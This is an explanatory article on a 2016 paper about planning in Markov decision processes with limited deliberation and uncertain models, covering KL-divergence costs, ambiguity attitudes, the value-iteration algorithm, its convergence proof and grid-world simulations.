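# Planning with limited deliberation and an untrusted model: the 2016 paper by Grau-Moya, Leibfried, Genewein and Braun

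## The paper and the two assumptions it drops

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out in advance what to do in each situation, using a model of how the world responds to actions. Classical methods assume that the planner can compute for as long as it needs and that its model is correct. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya et al., 2016) describes a method that drops both assumptions. One parameter limits how far the agent can depart from what it would have done without deliberating. A second sets how the agent treats doubt about its model, from expecting the worst, through trusting its own estimate, to expecting the best.

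In 2016, Jordi Grau-Moya was a doctoral student under Daniel Braun at the Max Planck Institutes for Intelligent Systems and for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. Their co-authors, Felix Leibfried and Tim Genewein, worked at the same institutes. The four posted a preprint in April 2016 and then published the paper in the proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference held in Riva del Garda, Italy, that September. The paper is also chapter 5 of Grau-Moya's thesis, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* (Grau Moya, 2016; the title page omits the hyphen), which he submitted in October 2016 and defended in June 2017. According to the thesis, he contributed the idea, the main equations and the algorithm, Leibfried analysed convergence, and Genewein helped with the simulations. Three of the other chapters report experiments on people, and much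 of the motivation for the planning method comes from economics and psychology.

### Bellman's recursion

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical form of a planning problem. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|a,s)$ and collects a reward $R$ that may depend on $s$, $a$ and $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

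Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in the paper's simulations, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.81 after two. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, so the agent can compare endless futures by their finite totals. The agent seeks the policy with the greatest expected discounted total. That total, starting from state $s$, is the value $V^*(s)$.

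Comparing all policies over an endless future looks hopeless. Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that nobody has to, because the value of a state depends only on the next reward and on the values of the states that can follow:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{a,s'} \pi(a|s)\, T(s'|a,s)\,\big[R + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

In words, a state's value is the most the agent can get, on average, from the reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state. A computer can solve this equation by value iteration, which means starting from any guess at the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the new guess, and repeating until the values settle.

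Suppose a state has two actions and no immediate rewards. The safe action always leads to a state worth 5. The gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8, and otherwise to a state worth −10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe action is worth 4.5 and the gamble 0.9 × (8 − 2) = 5.4, so the agent should gamble.

Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the recursion makes two implicit assumptions. One is that the agent can maximize over every possible policy without using any computational resources. This is harmless with two actions, but exact maximization means weighing every action against every outcome, which, as Grau-Moya notes, becomes intractable when the sets are large enough.

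The other assumption is that the agent knows the transition probabilities $T$. If the 0.8 in the example were 0.7, the gamble would be worth 3.6, well below the safe action (the two are equal at 0.75). An agent that planned with 0.8 when the truth was 0.7 would choose wrongly every time it came to that state. Worse, it would carry the inflated value back into its estimates for every earlier state from which it could get there. In practice the probabilities are often unknown, particularly early in learning, or the agent has a model that is wrong, and these two problems need different remedies.

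### A measure of deliberation

Dropping the assumption that search uses no resources requires a measure of how much an agent has deliberated. The idea that real decision-makers make do with limited computation, known as bounded rationality, goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s, and there are several ways to make it precise. Grau-Moya criticizes the main ones. Rules of thumb often work but generally lack formal guarantees. Looking for the best program a given machine can run gives a clean definition, but such programs are very hard to find. An agent can also weigh the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses, but this weighing is itself thinking that uses resources, which leads to an infinite regress.

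His way out, which he takes from earlier work by Pedro Ortega and Braun, is an agent that does not reason about its limits at all. It starts from a prior policy, $\rho(a|s)$, which is how it would act without deliberating. Deliberation turns this into the policy $\pi(a|s)$, and the limit is on how far $\pi$ can get from $\rho$. The measure of "how far" is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \log r(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\rho(a|s)}$$

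Here $r(a)$ is the factor by which deliberation has raised or lowered the probability of action $a$.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and without thinking it would choose each with probability one half. After some thought it goes left 90% of the time. Using base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The divergence would be exactly 1 bit if the agent went left every time, and zero if it stayed at fifty-fifty.

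The prior matters a great deal. If the agent already leaned left 90% of the time, then settling on left for certain costs only 0.15 bits, while settling on right costs 3.3. Going against a strong habit is expensive under this measure. An action to which the prior gives no chance at all has an infinite price, so no finite amount of deliberation can bring it in. (The divergence is also lopsided: measured from the other end, the first example gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53. It is a distance only in a loose sense.)

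Grau-Moya concedes that the link between bits of divergence and actual computing effort is unclear in general and has to be studied case by case. He gives one case where the two are linked, an agent that draws candidate actions from its prior and accepts or rejects each one. The smaller its deliberation parameter, the fewer draws such an agent needs. Another kind of algorithm, such as a program that searches a tree of moves, might spend its time quite differently.

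### Risk and ambiguity

Understanding the assumption of a known model requires the distinction between risk and ambiguity, which economists have drawn since Frank Knight in 1921. A bet on a fair coin carries risk, because the outcome is uncertain even though the probabilities are known. A bet on a coin of unknown bias also carries ambiguity, because the gambler doesn't know the probabilities. Experience reduces ambiguity but leaves the risk. After a few hundred tosses, the gambler has a good idea of the bias but still can't be sure of the next outcome. In the paper's title, "model uncertainty" means ambiguity about the transition probabilities.

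The distinction may not matter to a rational agent. Someone with no information about the bias would presumably put the chance of heads on the first toss at one half, as for the fair coin. Standard expected-utility theory then gives a bet on either coin the same value.

People do not behave that way, as Grau-Moya illustrates with a choice between two boxes that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. One box holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The subject picks a box, someone draws a ball from it at random, and the subject wins five dollars if the ball is white and nothing if it is black. About 70% of people choose the box with the known proportion, and they still choose it when the prize moves to the black balls. No single belief about the other box's contents explains both choices. If they avoided that box the first time because they thought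 less than half its balls were white, they should now want it because more than half would be black.

The 70% is probably not Ellsberg's own figure, although the thesis credits it to him. Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016), in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*, attribute it to a 2008 study by Pulford and Colman. That fits Moscati's account (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, in which Ellsberg imagines a choice and observes that several reasonable people chose against the theory. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, did insist that such people are not confused. He wrote that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that a simple decision rule can describe it.

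Grau-Moya and colleagues in the Tübingen group ran their own version of the experiment. They showed 16 subjects a hundred balls from an urn with an even mix, next to anywhere from zero to a hundred balls from an urn of unknown mix. The penalty for a bad draw was a force that resisted the subject's hand. When no balls from the unknown urn were visible, 13 of the 16 significantly preferred the known one. This is Ellsberg's pattern, and the preference weakened as more balls were shown. But when the experimenters displayed the uncertainty as partly covered bars instead of balls, the same people tended to prefer the ambiguous option. People's attitude to ambiguity seems to depend on how it is presented, so a theory of their choices has to allow for attraction as well as aversion. The 2016 planning method allows for both through the sign of one parameter.

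### Two lines of research

By 2016, several researchers had put KL divergences into planning problems. Emanuel Todorov, in papers of 2006 and 2009, did away with explicit actions. His agent directly chooses how the state will change, and its penalty is the divergence between the dynamics it imposes and the dynamics that would have run without it. This turns Bellman's recursion into a linear algebra problem, which is easier to compute. Ortega and Braun read the same equations as a theory of bounded rationality, in which the divergence penalizes departures from a prior strategy. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani used a similar penalty to describe the cycle of perception and action. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) continues this line of work, taking its penalty on planning from these researchers to model what a person should plan, and when.

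Earlier work in this line did not account for uncertainty about the model in MDPs. Tishby and Polani came close, as did Ortega and Braun, because they put an information cost on the environment's behavior as well as the agent's. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that this still differs from doubting the model. The cost in those earlier models applies to the state transitions themselves, so it makes the agent sensitive to risk even when the odds are known, as with a fair coin. Such an agent would keep shying away from a gamble even after learning the odds perfectly.

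Separate research had addressed uncertainty about the model. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff developed in his 2002 thesis, the agent holds a probability distribution over possible transition models and updates it as it observes what happens. This works well when the model is merely unknown. But because the agent trusts its distribution completely, the approach works less well, with no guarantee on performance, if the prior is bad or the true model is outside the family the agent considers.

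Robust planning starts from that worry. In 2005, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, and separately Garud Iyengar, worked out how to plan for the worst model in a permitted set. If the agent in the earlier gamble knows only that the chance of success is between 0.7 and 0.9, a robust planner assumes 0.7, values the gamble at 3.6, and takes the safe action. A Bayesian whose belief averages 0.8 values it at 5.4 and gambles. The robust planner is protected against every model in its set, but it can lose reward, and it never learns the odds because it never tries the gamble.

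For that reason, other researchers had their agents explore by planning as if the unknown were favourable, an approach usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty. An optimist evaluates the gamble at 0.9, calculates a value of 7.2, tries it, and learns from the result whether it is good or bad. Moscati traces the idea of combining optimism and pessimism to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1951 proposed scoring an action by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with the weight representing the decision-maker's optimism. A second version used the best and worst expected payoffs over a set of probability distributions, which is close to what the robust planners did half a century later.

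Most of the robust planners put no limit on the agent's computation and, like Bellman, took the maximum over policies.

Grau-Moya joins the two lines of research because both limits are always present. Any model of the environment is "inherently incorrect", he writes, and no person or machine has unlimited computation. He allows that in simple problems neither limit may be large enough to notice. This is a good argument for caring about both limits, but it would support two separate theories just as well. The case for a single theory is mathematical, since Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that some existing treatments of model uncertainty follow exactly the same principles as KL-penalized control. In their economics of robustness, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had used KL divergence to keep the models a pessimistic decision-maker imagines near a reference model, much as Ortega and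 Braun used it to keep a policy near a prior. In a talk at the GRASP Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, Genewein and Grau-Moya went a little further and counted ignorance of the environment as a limit on information processing, alongside the limits of the agent's own computation.

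## One formula for limited deliberation, optimism and pessimism

Grau-Moya and colleagues start from a single decision, in which an agent acts once and collects a reward. One penalty limits how far the agent can move from its prior policy, and another limits how far it can move from its belief about the model. Both penalties are KL divergences, so the same few lines of algebra solve both problems.

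For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with a reward of 0.2 and a gamble with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

### The price of changing a policy

Write $v(a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$. An agent with unlimited computation takes the action with the highest $v(a)$. A bounded agent starts from its prior policy $\rho$ and has to stay within some number of bits of it. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimizing under a constraint, turn this limit into a price of $1/\alpha$ per unit of divergence:

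$$F = \max_{\pi} \Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) - \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho)\Big]$$

$F$ is the free energy, a name from physics, where a similar expression trades energy off against entropy. Here it is what the decision is worth to an agent that pays for deliberation. The best policy multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

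$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\rho(a)\,e^{\alpha v(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{\alpha v(a)}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $v(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\big[\log Z + \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\rho(a)}\big]$, and put this into the objective. For any policy $\pi$ at all,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) - \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z - \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

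Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The agent therefore does best at $\pi = \pi^*$, where the free energy is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z$, or $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}_\rho\, e^{\alpha v(a)}$.

Suppose the gamble is the toss of a fair coin, worth 0 on average, and the agent would otherwise pick either action with equal probability. At α = 0 it still gambles half the time. At α = 3 it gambles 35% of the time, and at α = 30 about once in 400 choices.

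Since α sets the penalty for each bit of deliberation, not the total amount, the agent deliberates more when more is at stake. In the coin example it moves only 0.06 bits from its prior. If the gamble were worth −0.54, the agent would move 0.54 bits with the same α. The size of α is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as multiplying α by ten.

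### Tilting the belief

Now suppose the agent does not know its chance of winning, θ. Its belief μ is uniform, so every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given θ the gamble is worth $v_\theta = 2\theta - 1$, and the average over μ is 0, the same as for the fair coin.

An agent that does not fully trust μ plans with a biased belief ψ instead. For positive β it looks for the ψ that makes the action as good as possible, and for negative β the ψ that makes it as bad as possible. Either way the expression is

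$$\mathbb{E}_\psi[v_\theta] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\psi\|\mu)$$

When β is negative, the divergence term adds to the value. It still acts as a penalty because the pessimist minimizes the value, and the term raises it.

The algebra of the previous section carries over with μ in place of ρ and β in place of α. Let $\psi^*(\theta)$ be proportional to $\mu(\theta)\,e^{\beta v_\theta}$. Then for any ψ,

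$$\mathbb{E}_\psi[v_\theta] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\psi\|\mu) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\mu\, e^{\beta v_\theta} - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\psi\|\psi^*)$$

When β is positive, the last term can only lower the total, so the maximum is at $\psi^*$. When β is negative, the last term can only raise it, so the minimum is at $\psi^*$. The term is zero at $\psi^*$, so both agents value the action at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\mu\, e^{\beta v_\theta}$. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the same short proof for the pessimistic case, which mathematicians call the Donsker–Varadhan identity.

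For the uniform belief the average is an easy integral, and the gamble is worth $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\sinh\beta}{\beta}$. Putting this value into the policy formula, with α = 3 and an even prior, gives the probability of gambling:

| | β = 5 | β → 0 | β = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning under ψ* | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Expected payoff under ψ* | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Divergence term | −0.26 | 0 | +0.26 |
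| Value of the gamble | 0.54 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

One could object that β is unnecessary, because a different prior would give the same values. An ordinary Bayesian who put the chance of winning at 0.23 would also value the gamble at −0.54. Grau-Moya concedes that a biased prior could in principle also explain the data from one of his experiments, on cooperation between two players.

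The objection fails when the agent can bet on either side. Suppose the β = −5 agent bets on losing instead of winning, with the payoffs swapped. Its biased belief then tilts the other way, and the new bet is again worth −0.54. To value both bets at −0.54, an ordinary Bayesian would have to give each side of the same coin a 23% chance, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. People show this pattern with Ellsberg's boxes, preferring the box whose contents are known whichever colour wins. The formula reproduces the pattern because switching bets changes the biased belief without changing the underlying belief μ, which is based on the evidence.

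### Ambiguity without aversion to risk

If the agent learns that θ is exactly 0.5, only one model is left, so there is nothing to tilt and the agent values the gamble at 0 for every β. A risk-sensitive agent, a kind researchers had studied since the 1970s, applies the same exponential to the payoffs themselves and computes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta \cdot \text{payoff}}$. At β = −5 it values the fair coin at about −0.86.

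The formulas differ because the 2016 agent averages over the outcomes within each model before applying the exponential across models. For small β, both formulas are roughly the mean plus β/2 times a variance, but the variances differ. Under the uniform belief, the gamble's payoff has a variance of 1. Two thirds of that comes from the toss and would remain if the agent knew θ. The other third comes from not knowing θ, and the 2016 agent responds only to this part.

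Hashidate analyses a decision-maker with both kinds of caution, using one KL penalty for distrust of each model and another for distrust of the weights on the models. The two penalties reduce to a single one if and only if their parameters are equal. The decision-maker then values every bet by the risk-sensitive formula, using the average of the models. If both parameters were −5, the coin of unknown bias would be worth −0.86, the same as the fair coin, and Ellsberg's preference would disappear.

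The 2016 agent with negative β is the extreme case in which the agent does not distrust the individual models. Grau-Moya suggests adding risk-sensitivity to the planner so that it could stay cautious even after learning the odds, and he expects this to be straightforward. By Hashidate's theorem, the new parameter would have to differ from β, or the agent could no longer tell ambiguity from risk.

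### The agents at the limits

At extreme settings the two formulas turn into older methods. With the safe action still paying 0.2, the limiting agents behave as follows:

| Agent | α | β | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration, θ known | ∞ | any | 2θ − 1 | gambles if θ > 0.6 |
| Bayesian planner | ∞ | → 0 | 0 | safe |
| Robust planner | ∞ | −∞ | −1 | safe |
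| Pure optimist | ∞ | +∞ | 1 | gambles |
| Agent that cannot deliberate | 0 | any | same as the rows above, depending on β | fifty-fifty |

At either infinite setting of β, the agent ignores most of what it knows. The robust planner assumes the worst θ that its belief does not rule out, however improbable. After a thousand wins in a row, a Bayesian who began with a uniform belief still gives a tiny probability to values of θ near 0, so the robust planner still values the gamble at −1. At a finite β, the evidence affects the valuation, and the tilt fades as data accumulate.

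The Bayesian limit is more modest than its name suggests. As β goes to 0 the value becomes a plain average over models of an average over outcomes. Expected reward is linear in the transition probabilities, so the agent can average the models first:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{s'} T_\theta(s'|a,s)\,R\Big] = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[T_\theta(s'|a,s)\big]\,R$$

The right-hand side is ordinary planning with a single model, the posterior mean, and it doesn't include the value of what the agent might learn. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimal policy for an unknown MDP must account for expected information gain, and that finding such a policy is generally intractable.

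The omission matters when the choice repeats. Suppose the agent faces it forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. The mean-model planner takes the safe action every time, which is worth 2 in total. An agent that planned to learn could gamble once and then settle on one action for good. After a win, its estimate of θ rises to two thirds, and gambling from then on is worth a third per step, or 3.33 in total. After a loss, it takes the safe action from then on, which is worth 2. The average of 3.33 and 2, discounted by one step, is 2.4, so gambling first is better.

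Grau-Moya and colleagues call this limit Bayesian planning in the paper. The abstract of the thesis chapter calls it "Bayes Adaptive" planning, which is less accurate because Bayes-adaptive planning would include the value of learning.

### Does the divergence measure computation?

Interpreting α as a limit on computation depends on KL divergence being a reasonable measure of effort. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that it always is. They rely on the example of rejection sampling, which draws samples from the prior and accepts or rejects each one.

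Ortega, Braun and colleagues explain how this works in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). The agent accepts each drawn action with probability $e^{\alpha(v(a) - v_{\max})}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest available value, and otherwise draws again. The accepted action has exactly the distribution $\pi^*$. The expected number of draws is $e^{\alpha v_{\max}}/Z$, or about 1.5 for the optimist in the example, with α = 3 and β = 5.

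They also simulated a choice among a million options. The number of options the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α, so a small α saves this agent work. By their formula, the agent inspects about 19 options on average at α = 10. The average would be the same with a billion options if good ones were equally common.

But the divergence and the number of draws are not proportional. Rearranging the formulas shows that the logarithm of the expected number of draws equals the divergence plus α times the average shortfall from $v_{\max}$. Finding the best of a million equally likely options takes a divergence of about 20 bits and, on average, a million draws. With one more bit, the average rises to two million draws. The effort of drawing can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence, while the objective's penalty increases by the same amount for every bit.

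Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the effort a search takes. The effort depends only on the probability of hitting the target, is higher for harder targets, and adds up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, mainly because the effort must add up across stages.

Braun later loosened these requirements. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, define an elementary computation, in the simplest case, as moving some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Any function that rises with every such step can serve as a cost function, and KL divergence is one of many that qualify. The choice among them depends on the process, because checking a list item by item takes far longer than repeatedly halving a sorted list, even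 though both end at the same answer.

They still single out KL divergence because the total effort stays the same when an agent splits a decision into stages, whereas with other measures of effort in a broad family, splitting can reduce the total. They suggest that KL divergence may describe the minimum effort any strategy requires. On that reading, α sets a baseline for effort, and real machines will usually need more.

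The bounded policy describes what an agent with limited deliberation would do, but the 2016 method does not save any effort in computing it. The program evaluates every action and sums over all of them, which is at least as much work as picking the best one. Grau-Moya and colleagues call their algorithm computationally expensive and propose a sampling version as future work.

### One sign, two purposes

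Grau-Moya and colleagues justify the two signs of β separately. Pessimism keeps an agent safe by steering it away from unknown states, while optimism sends it to the same states to explore. One formula covers both, but it may only put two ideas in the same notation without unifying them.

The identity for the biased belief implies that the pessimist's value, minus an allowance for how far an alternative belief is from μ, is a lower bound on the action's expected reward under that belief. With β = −5, the gamble is worth at least −0.54 − $k$/5 under any belief at divergence $k$ from μ, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The optimist's value gives the matching upper bound, 0.54 + $k$/5. This is a good reason to maximize the lower bound when safety matters, and some reason to try actions with a high upper bound when the goal is to explore.

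The upper bound is a crude guide to exploration, though. In the endless version of the gamble, trying it once was worthwhile. If the agent can play only twice, with no discounting, gambling first is worth 0.27 and playing safe both times is worth 0.4. Under the optimistic formula, with β = 5 and an unchanged belief, the gamble beats the safe action by 0.34 per step in both cases, because the optimist's bonus does not depend on how often the agent will be able to use what it learns. Hashidate makes the related point that, for a fixed action, the exponential formula cannot be the value of acquiring information. Its optimistic form matches a model of wishful thinking that Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published in 2019.

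The resemblance to wishful thinking is closest when β equals α. The two layers then merge into one, with a single penalty on the action and the model together. The agent plans as if it could choose the coin's bias, penalized at the same rate as its choice of action.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested a closely related formula, which applies the exponential to the total reward a policy would earn under each model. In about 100 runs on a grid world, more optimistic agents lost more reward compared with the best policy, which the researchers attribute to too much exploration. The pessimistic and neutral agents did almost equally well. One small environment cannot establish how optimism performs in general, but the result shows that a positive β does not guarantee useful exploration.

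The single parameter is easier to defend as a description of people. The Tübingen subjects who avoided ambiguity when they saw balls tended to seek it when they saw bars, and a theory restricted to one sign of β could not have fitted both. But Grau-Moya notes that the model explains choices for a given β, not why β changes with the display. He also leaves open how to set β for artificial agents. The paper uses one β for every state and action, so its agent cannot be both curious about harmless unknowns and careful about dangerous ones.

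## The planning algorithm, its proof and its simulations

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action also depends on choices the agent has yet to make, under the same two limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore put the one-step formulas inside Bellman's recursion. The discounted value of the next state joins the reward, and both penalties apply again at every step:

$$F^*(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a \rho(a|s)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu(\theta|a,s)}\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{s'} T_\theta(s'|a,s)\big[R + \gamma F^*(s')\big]\Big)\Big)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

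Here θ is a full set of transition probabilities for one action in one state. The innermost sum is the action's value if θ is the true model. The average over μ combines these values into one value for the action, with β setting how far the result leans toward the high or low ones. The average over ρ then combines the values of the actions into one value for the state. The power α/β only converts from the scale set by β to the scale set by α.

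Because $F^*$ appears on both sides, the agent finds it by a version of value iteration:

1. Set $F(s) = 0$ for every state. Any other starting values would also work.
2. For each state and action, and for each possible model θ, compute the average of the reward plus γ times the current $F$ of the next state. Call this $v_\theta$.
3. Combine the models into one value for the action, $Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\mu\, e^{\beta v_\theta}$.
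4. Combine the actions into a new value for the state, $F(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a \rho(a|s)\, e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all states, each time using the values from the previous sweep, until they stop changing.
6. Read off the policy, proportional to $\rho\, e^{\alpha Q}$, and the biased belief, proportional to $\mu\, e^{\beta v_\theta}$.

One equation in the paper mistakenly sets $Z_\beta$, the average $\mathbb{E}_\mu\, e^{\beta v_\theta}$, equal to the best value the agent can get by tilting its belief. That value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_\beta$. For the gamble with β = 5, $Z_\beta$ is 14.8 and the value is 0.54. Grau-Moya repeats the error in chapter 5 of the thesis. It is harmless because the neighbouring equations, the algorithm and the convergence proof all use the correct expression.

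### Why the values settle

Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most $d$ in any state. After discounting, they differ by at most $\gamma d$, and averaging over next states cannot increase the difference. The exponential averages cannot increase it either, because raising every input by the same amount raises the result by exactly that amount, and raising a single input never lowers the result. After one sweep, the two guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$ in any state.

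If one of the guesses is the true solution, each sweep therefore shrinks the other guess's error by at least that factor. There can also be only one solution, because a sweep would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving each unchanged.

Grau-Moya and colleagues give a longer proof. They show first that the values converge for any fixed policy and belief, then that the best pair solves the recursion, and finally that the error shrinks by a factor of γ with each sweep. The shorter argument also works for many other planners. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that it holds for any way of scoring uncertain models that has the same two properties.

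The proof also bounds the number of sweeps needed. If rewards are at most η in size, values are at most η/(1 − γ) in size, so if all values start at zero, the error after $i$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^i \eta/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerated error of 0.01, 66 sweeps are enough. With γ = 0.99, the number rises to 917. It doesn't depend on α, β or the size of the world, although a larger world makes each sweep longer.

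The endless version of the gamble illustrates the bound. With α = 3 and β = 5, each choice between the gamble and the safe action has a free energy of 0.41. The first three sweeps give 0.41, 0.78 and 1.11, and the values converge to 4.11. The error shrinks by exactly 10% with each sweep and falls below 0.01 after 58 sweeps.

Pessimism complicates the proof that the best pair of policy and belief solves the recursion. An optimist chooses both its policy and its biased belief to raise the same total, but a pessimist chooses its policy to raise the total and its belief to lower it, so the worst belief might depend on the policy. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent choose the belief ψ separately for each state and action. The belief about one action then affects only that action's value, so the worst belief is the same however often the agent takes that action.

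Suppose the agent can bet on either side of the coin of unknown bias, and picks a side by tossing a fair coin of its own. Its expected payoff is zero whatever the bias. If a single belief had to cover both bets, no tilt in that belief could hurt this policy, but a tilt could hurt an agent that always bet on the same side. The worst belief would then depend on the policy, which would complicate the mathematics. With a separate belief for each bet, the agent with β = −5 values either side at −0.54, so mixing the two is also worth −0.54 (before any penalty for deliberation). Separate beliefs therefore make the mathematics simpler, but the agent sees no benefit in hedging.

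Some separation of this kind is unavoidable. Benyamine and colleagues note that robust planners cannot in general use Bellman's recursion unless the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. This assumption can be unrealistic. If the same wind blows across every square of a board, a bad gust on one square is evidence about the others, but an agent that treats the squares as independent will ignore that evidence.

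### Four agents in a grid world

The first simulation shows how the two parameters affect a plan. The agent moves one tile at a time across a nine-by-nine grid, from a start to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and falling into a hole gives −1, and either event sends the agent back to the start. Every other move gives −0.01. A few "chance tiles" push the agent to a neighbouring tile with probabilities it does not know. It begins with a uniform belief about these probabilities and, in this simulation, never updates it. Its prior policy is also uniform.

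Two routes run above the middle of the grid and two below, and the lower ones cross chance tiles. In each pair, one corridor is wide and the other is narrow but shorter. Each of the four agents prefers a different corridor:

| | Pessimist (β = −400) | Optimist (β = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Little deliberation (α = 3) | wide upper corridor | wide lower corridor |
| More deliberation (α = 11) | narrow upper corridor | narrow lower corridor, over two chance tiles |

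β decides between up and down. The pessimists assume that the chance tiles will push them somewhere bad, and the optimists assume the opposite. α decides between wide and narrow, because an agent that deliberates little often makes moves it did not need to make. If one move is worth 1 more than another, an agent with α = 3 is only about 20 times as likely to choose it, so a walk along the edge of a hole is dangerous. With α = 11 the ratio is about 60,000, and the agent can safely take the short way.

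This is the paper's best illustration of why the two limits belong in one planner. The agent with α = 3 takes a detour because its plan allows for its own future mistakes. A planner that found the best route for a perfect agent and only then added random errors would send this agent down the narrow corridor.

The simulation uses extreme values of β, though. At β = ±400, an agent with a uniform belief values the gamble at ±0.98, almost the same values as the pure optimist and the robust planner would give it. The simulation therefore shows little about the moderate attitudes that set this method apart from older ones.

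Grau-Moya and colleagues then ran each agent in two versions of the world. Each chance tile pushes the agent in a helpful direction with probability 0.999 in the friendly version, and in a harmful direction with the same probability in the unfriendly one. Otherwise, the agent moves to some other neighbouring tile. The difference should matter little to the pessimists, since they plan to avoid the chance tiles, but the optimists' plans depend on it. The paper maps where each agent spent 20,000 steps but does not report total rewards, so the results do not show how much an optimist gains in the friendly world or loses in the unfriendly one.

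### Learning while planning

In the second simulation, the agent learns as it moves through a smaller grid with four chance tiles. At each of 300 steps, it takes the first action of its plan, observes what happens, and plans again. Its belief about each chance tile is a Dirichlet distribution, in effect a count of how often each outcome has occurred. Grau-Moya and colleagues first fixed α at 12 and tried β at 0.2, 5 and 20, then fixed β at 0.2 and tried α at 5, 8 and 12.

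A lower α made the agent act more randomly. This led to more visits to the chance tiles but could also reduce reward in the long run, because an agent with a fixed α keeps making mistakes however much it has learned. In the thesis, Grau-Moya cites a method by Roy Fox and colleagues that starts this parameter at zero and raises it as the agent's estimates improve.

Higher optimism could also produce a lot of exploration. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that this optimism does no lasting harm, because β only acts on uncertainty that data will remove. At the very beginning, however, the agent with β = 0.2 did better, which they attribute to the "detrimental persistence with bad policies" that a high β can cause.

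The way they measured reward makes these results hard to interpret. After each new observation, they sampled ten runs of 2,000 steps "using the agent's current belief model", according to the caption. This may mean only that the agent planned with that model, but taken literally, it means that the runs took place in the world as the agent believed it to be. The early lead of the β = 0.2 agent would then be almost guaranteed, whatever the actual tiles were, because all the agents start with the same belief and this one plans for nearly the average of that belief.

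The reported spread is also across these ten runs, not across repeated attempts at learning, so it does not show how much the results depend on luck in the first few pushes. Neither simulation includes a rival planner. The second simulation used only positive values of β, so it also leaves out the pessimistic learner, the case that matters most for safety.

### How quickly β stops mattering

The claim that β has no effect in the long run is correct for any finite β, provided the agent keeps getting data. After $n$ plays of the gamble, about half of them wins, the agent's value for it differs from its average by roughly β/(2n). To bring this difference down to 0.01, an agent with β = 20 needs about 1,000 plays, and one with β = ±400 needs about 20,000.

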